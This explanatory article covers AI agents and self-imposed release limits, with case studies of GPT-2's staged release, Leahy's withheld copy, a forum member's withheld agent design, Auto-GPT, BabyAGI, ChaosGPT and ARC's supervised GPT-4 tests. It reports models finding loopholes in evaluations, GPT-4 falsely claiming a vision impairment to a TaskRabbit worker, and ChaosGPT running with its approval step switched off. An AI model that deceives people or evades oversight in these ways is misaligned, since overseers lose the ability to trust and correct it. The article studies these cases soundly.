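# Self-imposed limits on unreleased AI agents, and how they compare with formal release practice

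## What a promise not to release an AI agent covers

An AI agent is a language model (a program trained on very large amounts of text to produce text) that a developer has connected to tools and runs in a loop, so that it acts towards a goal over many steps. Companies, academic groups and individual programmers all build agent prototypes, which are experimental agents that their developers do not regard as finished products. Developers who describe a prototype in public often give an assurance that it is only an experiment and that they will not release it. OpenAI, for instance, described a prototype that took part in breaking into another company in 2026 as "not intended for release".

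A promise not to release an AI agent is a self-imposed limit, a restriction that the developer chooses to adopt and can lift at will. It commits the developer to publication restraint, which means not making code, weights, a design or access public. With a program that only writes text, the main worry is how other people might use it, and withholding the program addresses that fairly directly. An agent could also do damage through its own actions, even while its developer is the only person using it.

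### How a model becomes an agent

The programmer Simon Willison once collected 211 definitions of "agent" by asking on Twitter. In *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition* (2025), he settled on defining an agent as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". The glossary in *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, adds that an agent works with little or no human oversight.

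A language model only outputs text, so it cannot click a button or send a payment by itself. Some of its text may be a request to use a tool, such as a web browser or a payment form. The scaffold is the ordinary code around the model that gives it tools, memory and a loop. It reads each request, carries it out, and feeds the result back to the model as new text.

Suppose a user tells an agent to find the cheapest train to London on Friday morning and book it.

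1. The scaffold sends the model this goal, along with a description of the available tools: a search engine, a browser and a stored payment card.
2. The model outputs a request to search for trains. So far there is only text.
3. The scaffold runs the search and adds the results to the text that the model receives on the next turn of the loop.
4. The model outputs a request to open the railway's booking page and select the 8.15. The scaffold does so, and the railway's computer holds a seat.
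5. The model outputs a request to pay. The scaffold submits the card details, and money leaves the user's account.
6. The confirmation page comes back, the model outputs a closing message, and the loop stops.

The search sends a query to somebody else's computer but changes almost nothing there. The first effect that matters to anyone outside comes when the railway's computer holds the seat, because no other passenger can then buy it. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of 30 widely used agents, uses a similar threshold. It includes only systems with write access to a computer, which is permission to change things there as well as read them.

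Write access also changes how mistakes do harm. If a chatbot gives the wrong date for a train, the user may notice before paying, but an agent with the user's card will already have bought the ticket. Staufer and colleagues point out that chatbots often cause harm through a person who acts on their output, whereas an agent can cause it directly, for example by hacking websites on its own. Bengio and colleagues cite Manus, a popular commercial agent that already makes online purchases, and warn that agents give people less chance to step in before a failure does damage.

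The six steps are the same whether or not the developer has released the agent. The railway's computer handles a booking from a private prototype the same way as one from a commercial product.

### Three meanings of "unreleased"

People may take "unreleased" to mean that a system's parts are unpublished, that outsiders cannot use it, or that the running system cannot act on the world outside the developer's machines. Any one of these can be true without the other two.

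An AI system can be partly published, because its parts can be released separately. These parts include the source code, the training data, the general design and the weights, which are the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) calls the choice between "open" and "closed" a false dichotomy, because the benefits and risks depend on which combination of parts becomes public. Nearly all of the 30 agents in the index of Staufer and colleagues run on one of three families of models (GPT, Claude or Gemini). An individual who builds a prototype on one of these has no weights to withhold, so only the scaffold, or perhaps just the idea for it, stays private.

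Letting outsiders use a model is different from publishing it. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) arranges the options in six levels: fully closed, gradual or staged access, hosted access, access through the cloud or an API (an interface that lets other people's programs send requests to the model), downloadable, and fully open. At the hosted and API levels, a developer can serve a large public while keeping the weights on its own computers. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) separates release, which determines whether the parts of a system are available, from access, which covers what people need to use them. For example, a model with public weights is of little use to someone who lacks the hardware to run it.

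A company may make heavy use of an AI system that no outsider can access. Internal deployment is the use of a model for real work or research inside the company that built it, whether or not the company ever releases it. An agent that writes and runs code on the company's servers is therefore deployed in every practical sense, even if the public has never heard of it. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, define internal deployment by access "exclusively for the developing organization" and note that the internal version of a system may have different safeguards and permissions from the version the company sells.

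To keep a running system from acting on the outside world, a developer needs containment, which means technical and organisational measures that limit what the system can reach and who can reach it. The usual technical measure is a sandbox, an isolated computer environment meant to keep a program's actions from affecting anything outside it. A developer might cut the internet connection, or let the program write to only one folder. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, lists such confinement among its priorities for agents, so that their mistakes don't affect anything outside the sandbox. The companion report on managing agents adds principles with the same purpose, including least privilege (an agent gets only the permissions its task requires)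 and interruptibility (people can stop the agent while it runs).

The ticket agent shows how much these meanings differ. If a programmer keeps it on a laptop, tells nobody how it works and lets nobody else use it, the agent is unreleased by any ordinary standard, but it still buys real tickets with real money. Another programmer might publish all of the same agent's code but run it only against an imitation of the railway's website, on a machine with no internet connection. That agent is public, but no mistake in that run can leave anyone without a seat.

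Publication restraint by itself secures at most the first meaning, that the parts are unpublished, because even unpublished parts can leak. The developer does not upload the weights, post the code or open the system to customers. This does not change the permissions of the program that is already running. It also does not keep outsiders away, since someone with a stolen password can get in even if the developer hands out no accounts. Keeping them out takes access controls, which belong to containment.

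### The case for restraint

The assurance still has considerable advantages. The developer gives up little beyond attention or income, and the limit takes effect the day the developer decides on it, without waiting for a law or an inspectorate. This matters because, as Bengio and colleagues report, AI risk management remains largely voluntary, and only a few legal regimes have begun to make parts of it compulsory. For many experiments, the developer's own limit may be the only one.

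Withholding an agent's weights also leaves the developer free to publish them later, whereas published copies cannot be recalled. Casper and colleagues describe the resulting spread of risk as irreversible, with safeguards that later users can remove fairly easily. This is a strong reason to wait when nobody yet knows what a system can do.

Keeping an agent unreleased also limits how often its faults occur, because fewer people use it. Suppose, for illustration, that the ticket agent buys the wrong ticket once in every hundred bookings. A developer who books two journeys a month would get a wrong ticket about once in four years. If 10,000 people used the same agent at the same rate, it would buy 200 wrong tickets every month. Stix and colleagues accept that internal use of small, specialised systems is in most cases less likely to pose severe risks.

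The law already treats some small experiments leniently on similar grounds. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), a legal commentary, draws a comparison with REACH, the European Union's chemicals regulation, which exempts scientific research from some obligations if it is done under controlled conditions and uses less than one tonne of a substance a year. Pistillo suggests that one plausible reason is that accidents under such conditions would do more limited harm. For conditions to count as controlled, the European Chemicals Agency asks for procedures that minimise or control the exposure of people and the environment, such as restricting the substance to qualified people and collecting the waste. A chemist who merely promised not to sell the substance would not meet that test. Applied to agents, the comparison supports leniency towards small, contained experiments, but not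 towards agents that are merely kept secret.

The argument from scale roughly holds for errors such as wrong train tickets, where harm grows with the number of users. It applies less well to a highly skilled agent with wide permissions, which can do a lot of damage with one user, or with none watching. Stix and colleagues confine their report to highly advanced systems for this reason. They argue that using such systems internally could carry greater risks than earlier systems did after their release.

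A developer who withholds an agent also deprives outsiders of whatever they would have learned from its faults. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, point out that published research can help people build protections as well as misuse a technology. In computer security, disclosing a software flaw often favours the defenders, who can then repair it. Shevlane and Dafoe argue that AI researchers cannot assume the same of their own work, so the case for publishing has to be made for each result.

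### Four ways the assurance can fail

**Someone else may build the same thing.** Shevlane and Dafoe count independent discovery among the factors that decide whether publication helps attackers or defenders more. If others are about to find the same result, keeping it private only delays its spread until they do. Casper and colleagues put models with public weights 3 to 12 months behind the most advanced ones on common benchmarks, depending on the capability. The delay is probably shorter for a scaffold, since it is ordinary code and rivals can rent the same underlying model. A delay of a few months may still be useful if somebody uses it to prepare.

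**Someone gets access.** An intruder may copy the weights, an employee may leak the code, or an invited tester may share a login. A developer can cancel a login but cannot recall copied weights, just as it could not recall weights it had released deliberately. Outsiders can also copy a model's abilities more slowly, through its outputs. In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model to imitate the answers of a stronger "teacher". According to Bengio and colleagues, some researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models this way on as few as 1,000 examples, and the technique can spread abilities even from models whose weights are private. Distillation requires the teacher's answers, so the risk is much greater for a system that outsiders can query than for one they cannot reach.

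**The system itself acts outside its limits.** This can happen even if the developer keeps its promise not to release the agent. The sandbox may have a gap, or the developer may have granted a permission that the task did not need, and the agent's loop then carries out the action. Testing beforehand gives only partial warning. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and find loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed. Preventing such actions depends on containment and on someone who watches the agent and can stop it, not on withholding release.

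**The developer changes course.** A developer can drop a limit it adopted by choice because a competitor has moved first, money has run short, or the experiment worked. Often it never promised to keep the limit. Pistillo notes that internal deployment may be permanent or a stage on the way to release, and that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before the public could use it. During such a period, outsiders have little means of telling whether the deployment is permanent or will lead to release. Staufer and colleagues left company-internal products and limited pre-releases out of their index, and even for the 30 public agents they found no public information for 135 of 240 safety-related entries.

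## A student decides not to publish a copy of GPT-2, 2019

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-2 but declined to publish the full version. GPT-2 had no tools and could only write text, so withholding it should be about as effective as withholding any model can be. But other people could build the same model, and within four months a student said he had.

### OpenAI's staged release

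OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) describes GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), which OpenAI trained to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. GPT-2 is far less capable than Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic withheld from the public in 2026. Getting a good passage took a few tries, and even on familiar topics only about half the passages were reasonable. Some described fires burning under water. OpenAI still feared that people would use GPT-2 to mass-produce fake news, spam and abuse, or to impersonate others online.

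OpenAI published a technical paper and a much smaller version of GPT-2, but withheld the large model's weights, the training code and the dataset. It called this an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right. It expected other researchers to reproduce the model, but hoped that fewer organisations would be able to do so at first, which would leave more time for discussion.

In May OpenAI turned the decision into a staged release, which means release in steps, to more people or with more capability each time.

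| Month in 2019 | Parameters in the version OpenAI published | What else OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | Published a technical paper |
| May | 355 million | Published sample texts from all four sizes and began sharing the two larger models with partners |
| August | 774 million | Published a standard legal agreement for sharing models between organisations |
| November | 1.5 billion | Published a program for detecting GPT-2's text |

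(Early posts give the two smallest sizes as 117 and 345 million, which OpenAI later corrected.)

*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI's report on the process, explains that the gaps between releases gave OpenAI time to study each model size before deciding on the next. Four outside groups, at Cornell, Middlebury, Oregon and Texas, studied the unreleased models under agreements each negotiated with OpenAI. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) warns that testers in this sort of arrangement may worry that the developer will cut off their access if they publish unflattering results, and recommends that a neutral third party choose who gets early access.

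A staged release also fails if the later stages leak. Solaiman gives the example of Stable Diffusion, an image generator whose weights leaked 12 days after Stability AI first offered it as a hosted service in 2022.

### Leahy's copy

On 6 June 2019, Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in computer science at the Technical University of Munich, published two posts. In the technical one, *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, he announced that he had trained his own version of the largest GPT-2 and would release it on 1 July "if, and only if, no one shows me a convincing reason not to". He had worked on it for around 200 hours and spent €600 to €800. A Google research programme lent him, free of charge, the specialised chips for the expensive part, about a week of training.

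The other post was a long essay in favour of publishing. Leahy argued, among other things, that the technology might push people to deal better with misinformation online, and he asked readers to send him arguments against his plan.

OpenAI got in touch almost at once. Leahy talked for about an hour with three of its staff, Jack Clark, Alec Radford and Jeff Wu. This improved his opinion of the company, but he was still inclined to publish. A conversation with Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies risks from AI, changed his mind. On 13 June Leahy announced in "The Hacker Learns to Trust" that he would not release the model.

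Leahy still stood by most of what he had written about GPT-2, but his new argument concerned later models. He reasoned that someone would eventually build something truly dangerous, and that researchers would need accepted safety norms before then. Careers and market share depend on publishing first, so anyone who stops for more tests is at a disadvantage. If colleagues also ridicule people for delaying, developers will compete by dropping precautions. He therefore wanted the field to treat a delay for further evaluation as normal, and to respect a developer's safety concerns even if they later turn out to be wrong.

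By then he also knew that his copy was poor. In *Addendum*, a short post from the same day, he gave scores he had worked out with OpenAI's help. The scores are perplexities, which measure how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. For a text of N words, perplexity is exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ), where pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the actual next word. A model that gave every correct word a probability of one in 20 would score 20.

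| Test text | GPT-2 | Leahy's copy | Best result before GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiText-2 | 18.67 | 43.79 | 39.14 |
| LAMBADA | 8.63 | 109.47 | 99 |
| Penn Treebank | 36.51 | 202.29 | 46.54 |

The last column comes from OpenAI's February announcement, which gives slightly different scores for GPT-2 itself, so the comparison is rough. Still, the copy did worse on all three tests than the best model from before GPT-2. Leahy admitted to beginner's errors in his first evaluation, such as letting training text into the test data. He doubted that the copy was as dangerous as even the smallest version of GPT-2, which anyone could already download.

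He still gave one practical reason for withholding the copy. Another developer might start from his weights and reach a stronger model with less computing power, and he believed the faults in his training were easy to fix. But in a comment under his essay, he called the decision mostly symbolic. Learning that the copy was weak had at first made him more inclined to publish, because most of the safety worries no longer applied.

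Leahy withheld only one set of weights. He had already published his training code, instructions for building the dataset, and a smaller model that was, by his account, the largest GPT-2 then available. Ecosyste.ms, a directory of open-source software, lists the code under a permissive licence, with 338 copies made by other users as of 2024. Someone with similar hardware could have produced another set of weights in about a week.

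### The copy that did come out

OpenAI reported in August that it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Nobody had yet published a full-size model. Two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published one later that month.

In *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues put the market value of the computing used for training, which Google provided, at about $50,000. They adapted the code of Grover, a similar model from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, and reported perplexities close to GPT-2's on most tests.

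The two students' reasons for publishing their copy were nearly the opposite of Leahy's reasons for withholding his. They argued that OpenAI's delay could work only if GPT-2 was hard to copy, and they had just copied it with no experience of language modelling. Many others could do the same, so keeping their copy private would protect nobody. Publishing it would help people detect machine-written text, because they considered large language models the best tool for that. They had also tried several times to reach GPT-2's developers with technical questions, without success, whereas Leahy spoke with three of the developers for an hour after announcing a release date.

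Synced (2019), a technology news site, reported OpenAI's release of the full model on 5 November. In its final post OpenAI wrote that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". The post gives other findings that bear on the risk:

- **Credibility.** Cornell's researchers asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text out of 10. The largest model scored 6.91 and the next largest 6.72, so the last step in the release added little.
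- **Propaganda.** Middlebury's researchers trained GPT-2 further on extremist writing from four ideologies and got it to produce propaganda for each.
- **Detection.** OpenAI's detector identified the largest model's text about 95% of the time, which OpenAI considered too low for the detector to work alone.

The evidence on misuse is limited. Solaiman and colleagues watched public websites and forums where people might plan to misuse the model. They found some talk of spam and phishing but no working code, and the people discussing it showed little technical skill. They acknowledge that they could not see what governments or well-organised criminals were doing. If someone had quietly posted GPT-2's text in bulk, it would have been hard to prove with a detector that had OpenAI's error rate. The evidence supports the view that amateurs did not rush to abuse GPT-2, but it does not show whether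 the nine-month delay had anything to do with that.

### The unilateralist's curse

Several groups had a copy and held it back, but two students who disagreed with them published theirs. Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas had already described this pattern in *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2013). They imagine a group of people who can each take some step alone, such as publishing a discovery, and who all care only about the common good. Each person estimates, with some error, whether the step would do more good than harm. If the step is in fact harmful, most of them will probably see that and hold back. But it takes only one to go ahead, and that will be whoever has overestimated the benefits the most. The larger the group, the more likely it is that someone's error is large enough to make them act.

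The arithmetic is short. Suppose that each of n developers independently has a probability p of publishing. The chance that one developer holds back is 1 − p. The chance that all of them do is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times, so the chance that at least one publishes is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With p at 5%:

- for one developer, the chance of publication is 5%;
- for 10 developers, it is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%;
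- for 50 developers, it is 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92%.

Each of the 50 developers would have to cut its own chance of publishing to about 0.1% to bring the chance that at least one publishes back down to 5%. A developer can be very careful by ordinary standards and still belong to a group in which someone is almost certain to publish.

Bostrom and colleagues derive p from the size of people's errors. In one of their examples, the true value of the step is −1, and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Each person has a 16% chance of wrongly judging the step to be good. With only four people, the chance that at least one takes it is about 50%.

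These figures assume that developers judge independently, but developers read the same papers and listen to the same colleagues. If all 50 always reached the same conclusion, they would act as one developer and the chance of publication would stay at 5%. Real groups fall somewhere between these two cases. Suppose that one time in ten a persuasive case for publishing circulates and raises each developer's chance of publishing to 41%, and that otherwise the chance is 1%. The average is still 5%, but the chance that someone publishes falls to about 19% with 10 developers and 46% with 50. However, people who share their judgements also share their mistakes. A commenter on *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that if most of a group takes its opinion from one guru, the majority amounts to one vote.

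Discussion can help even if people still disagree afterwards. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people first share their evidence and reasoning. If they still disagree, each can leave the decision to the group while keeping a private opinion, which they sum up as "comply in action, defy in thought". Leahy did both when he announced his plan more than three weeks ahead, asked for objections, and then decided not to publish the model, though he still believed most of his original case.

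A cautious developer can also allow for the curse on their own, by considering what being the only one in favour would imply. If several others have the same model and none has published it, that is evidence that the benefits are smaller than they look. In another of the paper's examples, the best rule for a person in a group of four is to act only if they estimate the step's value at more than 1, whereas someone who was the only person able to act would do so on any estimate above zero.

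The formula gives the chance that somebody publishes, whether publishing is a good idea or a bad one. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* makes this its main objection, and counts the unilateral action of Ignaz Semmelweis, among others, as strongly beneficial. It argues that a general habit of deferring to the group would slow progress, and Bostrom and colleagues concede that much of what people now recognise as progress began with mavericks. On the evidence from November 2019, Gokaslan and Cohen may well have been right about GPT-2. The curse matters more for a system that could do severe and irreversible harm, because a single person who underestimates the danger could release it.

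### Was the restraint worth practising?

Leahy's argument for holding back does not depend on GPT-2 being dangerous. If researchers must learn to wait for one another's safety checks, they can learn with little risk on a harmless model.

The usual reply is that withholding a model only delays scrutiny by outsiders, and this is partly true of OpenAI. Solaiman and colleagues found that detectors trained on the smaller models' text did worse on the larger models' text, so researchers who had only the small versions were at a disadvantage. OpenAI partly made up for this in May by publishing sample texts from every model size, around 250,000 for each generation setting it had used. Outsiders still could not train the full model further and test detectors on the results. When OpenAI did this with Amazon reviews, a simple detector's accuracy fell to 76%.

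The reply is weak against Leahy. His copy predicted text so badly that researchers would have learned little about the real GPT-2 by studying it, and people who wanted to learn how to train such a model already had his code. His decision to withhold the model therefore had almost no effect on the public, harmful or protective.

OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 had mixed results as an example to others. Solaiman and colleagues list several groups that took a similar approach in 2019. Grover's developers released their model in steps, and Hugging Face kept some of its language models private. The students at Brown did not share this norm, and it did not restrain them. OpenAI had wanted to set an example from the start, and said in February that it hoped its experiment would serve as a case study for discussions about releasing models. By November, other developers had published larger models,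 so holding GPT-2 back no longer protected much, but OpenAI kept to its schedule to give the field a complete example of a staged release.

Leahy's argument also leaves out the risk that if developers keep withholding models that turn out to be harmless, fewer people will believe the warning when it is justified. MIT Technology Review (2019) reported that some researchers had dismissed OpenAI's decision as a publicity stunt. Leahy wanted colleagues to respect such concerns even when they prove mistaken, which is a lot to ask of people who lose access each time. The request is more reasonable when the developer sets a date for review and reports what it learned. OpenAI promised in February to discuss its strategy again in six months, and did so in August. Leahy's decision included no review date and no tests.

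Leahy did not later oppose open publication in general. According to Wikipedia's *Connor Leahy*, he co-founded the research group EleutherAI in July 2020, and its first aim was to replicate GPT-3, OpenAI's larger successor to GPT-2.

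## An agent design kept private for a year, and the release of Auto-GPT, 2022–2023

A design is easier to reproduce than a trained model like Leahy's copy of GPT-2, because another person only has to think of it. Around 2022, a researcher who writes as Ozyrus on LessWrong, a forum with many posts about risks from AI, drafted a design for an agent and kept it private for fear of speeding up AI progress. He published it in spring 2023 as *ICA Simulacra* (Ozyrus, 2023) because other people had since built similar systems.

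### The design

ICA stands for identity, context and action. Identity is a written description of the agent's personality, goals and taboos, which the model receives at every step. Context describes what is going on around the agent. For a chatbot this is the conversation so far, but Ozyrus expected the first useful agents to work with the contents of a browser window. The model reads both and outputs an action such as "Click" or "Type", which small separate programs carry out. The agent can also write notes to a database and read them later.

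So far, the design is the same loop that a ticket-buying agent runs, but Ozyrus wanted two more features. The model would run at short, regular intervals and decide each time whether to act, instead of waiting for a question. Every so many hours, it would also train further on its own recent experience, a process he compared to sleep.

He thought several pieces were still missing. Models could take in only about 2,000 tokens (words or parts of words) at a time, and the computing power needed to run them continuously was far out of reach. He also expected that a model would need new kinds of training data to do anything productive in such a system.

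### Reasons for silence and for speaking

Ozyrus had held the post back over "concerns of burning timelines", meaning that it might bring artificial general intelligence (AGI) closer and leave less time to make it safe. AGI is a loosely defined term for a system that can do most of the intellectual work people do. Ozyrus thought there was a more than 90% chance that the first weak AGI would have his architecture, so he had good reason to treat a blog post about it as dangerous.

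By spring 2023, after the excitement over ChatGPT, other developers had proposed, built and tested similar systems. Ozyrus concluded that the design was no longer secret, if it ever had been. He also expected publication to do some good, because he thought developers could make this kind of agent safe. Such an agent plans in ordinary language, so people can read its reasoning and filter its commands. Companies already train chatbots to avoid harmful text, and he expected this training to carry over to actions, which are also text until a program executes them. He thought the first agents would be slow, too.

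He left the draft almost unchanged and labelled his later additions as notes. The safety arguments have no such label, so they were apparently a year old too. He had kept them from other researchers when he kept the design private.

A commenter under the post was less optimistic. Training a large model takes a lot of work, but "a small team or even a single programmer" could build a fairly capable agent by paying for access to OpenAI's model and using LangChain, a free toolkit for linking requests to a language model. The commenter feared that such an agent might improve very suddenly when somebody connected it to a stronger model or gave it more tools. If so, one careful author keeping a design private offers little protection, because any other developer can go ahead, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse.

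### The custom of withholding hazardous ideas

Ozyrus was following a custom of the forum. Its members use "infohazard" for information that could do harm if it spread, and many think that people who have such ideas about AI should keep them private. They disagree about the details. LessWrong's *Information Hazards*, an index of posts on the subject, includes a 2020 call for a policy on AI infohazards and a 2022 post by Eliezer Yudkowsky, the forum's founder, against using the word for collectively destructive information. In a 2023 post, Thane Ruthenis asked people not to share information that would be hazardous if other people's views of AI risk were right, even if their own views differed.

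Conjecture, an AI safety company, put its version of the custom in writing in its *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022), which made Connor Leahy, by then the head of the company, its infohazard coordinator. The policy covered information that could speed up the arrival of AGI, such as a technique for training models faster. It even barred staff from revealing to outsiders that Conjecture was interested in a published technique, since this might draw attention to the technique.

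Every project had one of three levels of disclosure. Only people on a written list could know about a secret project. Staff could discuss a private project with certain groups, such as everyone at Conjecture or another safety organisation, and a public project with anybody. A project that could conceivably make AI more capable was secret by default. It could move from private to public only if all its members agreed and a strong majority of trusted outsiders approved. Anyone who leaked on purpose faced immediate dismissal.

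The written lists follow from the same arithmetic as the unilateralist's curse, since it takes only one person to leak a secret. Conjecture worked it out for 30 people:

| Chance that one person keeps the secrets | Chance that all 30 do | Number of people at which a leak becomes more likely than not |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 74% | 69 |
| 95% | 21% | 14 |
| 90% | 4% | 7 |

The last column applies the same arithmetic to other group sizes. Even with very reliable colleagues, a secret is fairly safe only if no more than a few dozen people know it.

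Conjecture admitted that ideas are very hard to keep track of, and preferred to restrict whole projects or collections of code. It designed the policy to prevent accidental leaks, not spying. The calculation leaves out people who reach the same idea on their own and so aren't on anybody's list. The policy specified who could know a secret but gave little guidance on what should be kept secret. Conjecture planned to write better guidelines after a few months' trial.

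Ozyrus mentions no reviewer and no date for reconsidering his decision. Conjecture's private level would have suited his case fairly well, because he could have sent the draft to a few safety researchers without showing it to everyone who might build the agent.

### What the year of silence achieved

Keeping the design private probably did not delay the development of AI agents. In 2022, developers were held back more by the lack of a good enough model than by not having thought of running one in a loop. Ozyrus had doubted that the models of the time would be useful in his design. After OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, he noted that the ability to use tools seemed to have emerged by itself, although OpenAI might have trained for it. Two popular agents built on GPT-4 appeared within three weeks of its release. Ozyrus's post cites an early version of one of them as an example, so its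 developer cannot have got the idea from him.

Ozyrus could not have known this in advance, and he lost little by staying silent beyond some credit for the idea. If the design had been the missing piece, a year's delay might have been very valuable. But people who had never heard of the design could not have used that year to prepare for it. When the post appeared, a commenter was still asking whether any safety research on such architectures existed.

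### Auto-GPT and BabyAGI

Toran Bruce Richards, who runs a small company in Edinburgh called Significant Gravitas, uploaded Auto-GPT to the code-sharing site GitHub on 30 March 2023. The user gives the program a goal, and GPT-4 breaks it into tasks, puts them in order and works through them with tools such as a web browser. The program stores results in an external memory, which lets the model correct itself and add new tasks. Auto-GPT soon topped GitHub's list of popular projects.

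Yohei Nakajima, an investor in Seattle, built the other agent. Kahn reported in *BabyAGI is taking Silicon Valley by storm. Should we be scared?* (2023) that Nakajima had noticed people using ChatGPT as a "co-founder" to draft business plans, and wondered whether GPT-4 could run an entire company. He shared a prototype on Twitter on 28 March. In an interview quoted in Arize's *What Is BabyAGI?*, he recalled a friend asking whether he had just built a baby AGI. When people then asked him to publish the code, he used the nickname because his own title, "task-driven autonomous agent", was cumbersome.

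The published version was only 140 lines long, including 35 that were comments or blank, according to *BabyAGI*, Nakajima's instructions that came with the code. GPT-4 had written the accompanying paper from the code. The paper's abstract, which the Lifeboat Foundation reposted as *Task-driven Autonomous Agent Utilizing GPT-4, Pinecone, and LangChain for Diverse Applications*, listed a "security/safety agent" among possible future improvements.

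Nakajima told Kahn that he was mainly an investor and new to GitHub, and that he was surprised when other developers started running his code. His version was limited to listing tasks and writing responses to them, and did not carry any of them out. The code's GitHub page, Nakajima's *babyagi* (2023), dates from 3 April. By 15 April, when Kahn's article appeared, several developers, including a team at LangChain, had made versions that acted on the internet. By May 2025 users had made 2,808 copies of the project on GitHub, and Nakajima had no say in what those copies did.

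### ChaosGPT and the warning label

Auto-GPT normally required the user to approve each step. Users could turn this off by adding the word "continuous" to the command that started the program. The instructions advised against this, warning that the agent might "run forever or carry out actions you would not usually authorize" and that users who went ahead did so at their own risk.

On 5 April, six days after the upload, an anonymous user posted a video of a modified Auto-GPT called ChaosGPT. The Quint's *There's an AI Bot Named ChaosGPT* lists its five goals, which included destroying humanity, establishing global dominance and attaining immortality. The user turned on continuous mode despite the on-screen warning. According to Know Your Meme, a site that documents internet culture, the agent searched Google for nuclear weapons and saved what it found, and more than 119,000 people watched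 the video within a week. Vice's *Someone Asked an Autonomous AI to Destroy Humanity* adds that the program could recruit other AI agents to help with research and that it posted threats on Twitter, which was as far as it got.

A warning label can still be useful. A user who learns from it that an agent can run up a large bill overnight may set a spending limit. Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist whom Kahn interviewed, considered such bills the most immediate risk of these agents, and Nakajima's instructions also warned about them. Users have good reason to heed this warning because they would pay the bill themselves.

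People harmed by someone else's agent never see its warning label, and the user who does see it may not care. ChaosGPT's user wanted the behaviour that the label warned about. Suppose, for illustration, that 3,000 people run an agent and one in 1,000 would use it to do serious harm. The chance that at least one of them does is 1 − 0.999^3000, or about 95%. A label that deterred half of these people would be remarkably effective, but the chance would still be about 78%. A label that was equally effective against surprise bills would halve their total cost. Labels therefore reduce small, frequent harms more than they reduce the chance of a rare, severe one.

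Auto-GPT's approval step was a better safeguard than the program's label because it made the program stop and wait for an answer, but the user could switch it off by turning on continuous mode. Richards could have left that mode out, but the code was public, so another programmer could probably have added it in an afternoon.

Some warning labels are partly a joke. Osika (2024), in *A maximally general LLM agent*, published an agent that executes whatever code the model writes. Its first version had 16 lines of code. Osika labelled it "Don't run it", then explained how to run it, for readers who are "destructively curious". He made it mainly as a meme to show how powerful language models had become, but he wrote that it could "mess up your computer or worse", and the label was the only safeguard he provided.

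OpenAI had a stronger form of control over all GPT-4 agents. The agents ran on users' computers, but each step required an answer from OpenAI's servers, so OpenAI could stop an agent by cutting off the account it used. A commenter on *Agentized LLMs will change the alignment landscape*, a LessWrong post from April 2023, pointed out that an agent built on a model with public weights could not be stopped this way. Nathan Benaich, an investor, told Kahn that free models might one day match GPT-4, which would put agents of this strength beyond any one company's control.

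### The supervised test of GPT-4

Before OpenAI released GPT-4, it gave early versions to the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit whose evaluation team later became METR. ARC tested whether the model could acquire money and computing power, copy itself to new servers and avoid being shut down. ARC published more details in *Update on ARC's recent eval efforts* (METR, 2023) on 17 March 2023, nearly two weeks before Auto-GPT appeared.

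Like Auto-GPT, ARC's scaffold let the model run code, reason in writing and hand tasks to fresh copies of itself, but a researcher supervised the model and could intervene at any step. In the best-known episode, the model asked a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people for small jobs, to solve an online puzzle meant to keep robots out. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model claimed to have a vision impairment. A researcher copied each message into the chat by hand and could have withheld any of them. ARC found the early versions it tested ineffective at copying themselves and acquiring resources.

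The team described a later round in detail in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023). They ran four agents on 12 tasks, from finding a password in a file to carrying out a phishing attack, in which a fake message tricks somebody into giving up a login. If an agent's next action would affect the real world, a person first checked that it was safe. Sometimes this person blocked the action and made up a plausible result so that the test could continue.

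In the phishing task, for example, the agent had to obtain the login of a Harvard student who had agreed to be the target. The overseers arranged to receive any phishing email themselves and to play the student's part. They also overrode ten refusals, about 6% of the agent's actions, by replacing sentences such as "I cannot complete this task" with a promise to make a plan. Kinniment and colleagues did this to measure the agent's ability rather than its willingness. The agent took more than a hundred actions but researched a different person with the same name as the student.

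The agents completed only the easiest tasks, which fits with how little ChaosGPT achieved. *ARC Evals new report*, a summary of the study, calls it highly unlikely that casual users of these models could come close to making an agent that survives and spreads by itself.

ARC's precautions were a form of containment, whereas Auto-GPT in continuous mode gave the same base model similar tools without a supervisor. Kinniment and colleagues also practised publication restraint by withholding their agents' code at the time. Anyone who stole the code would have gained a fairly ordinary scaffold. ARC's precautions took a lot of staff time, which was practical for 48 runs but would not be for thousands of hobbyists.

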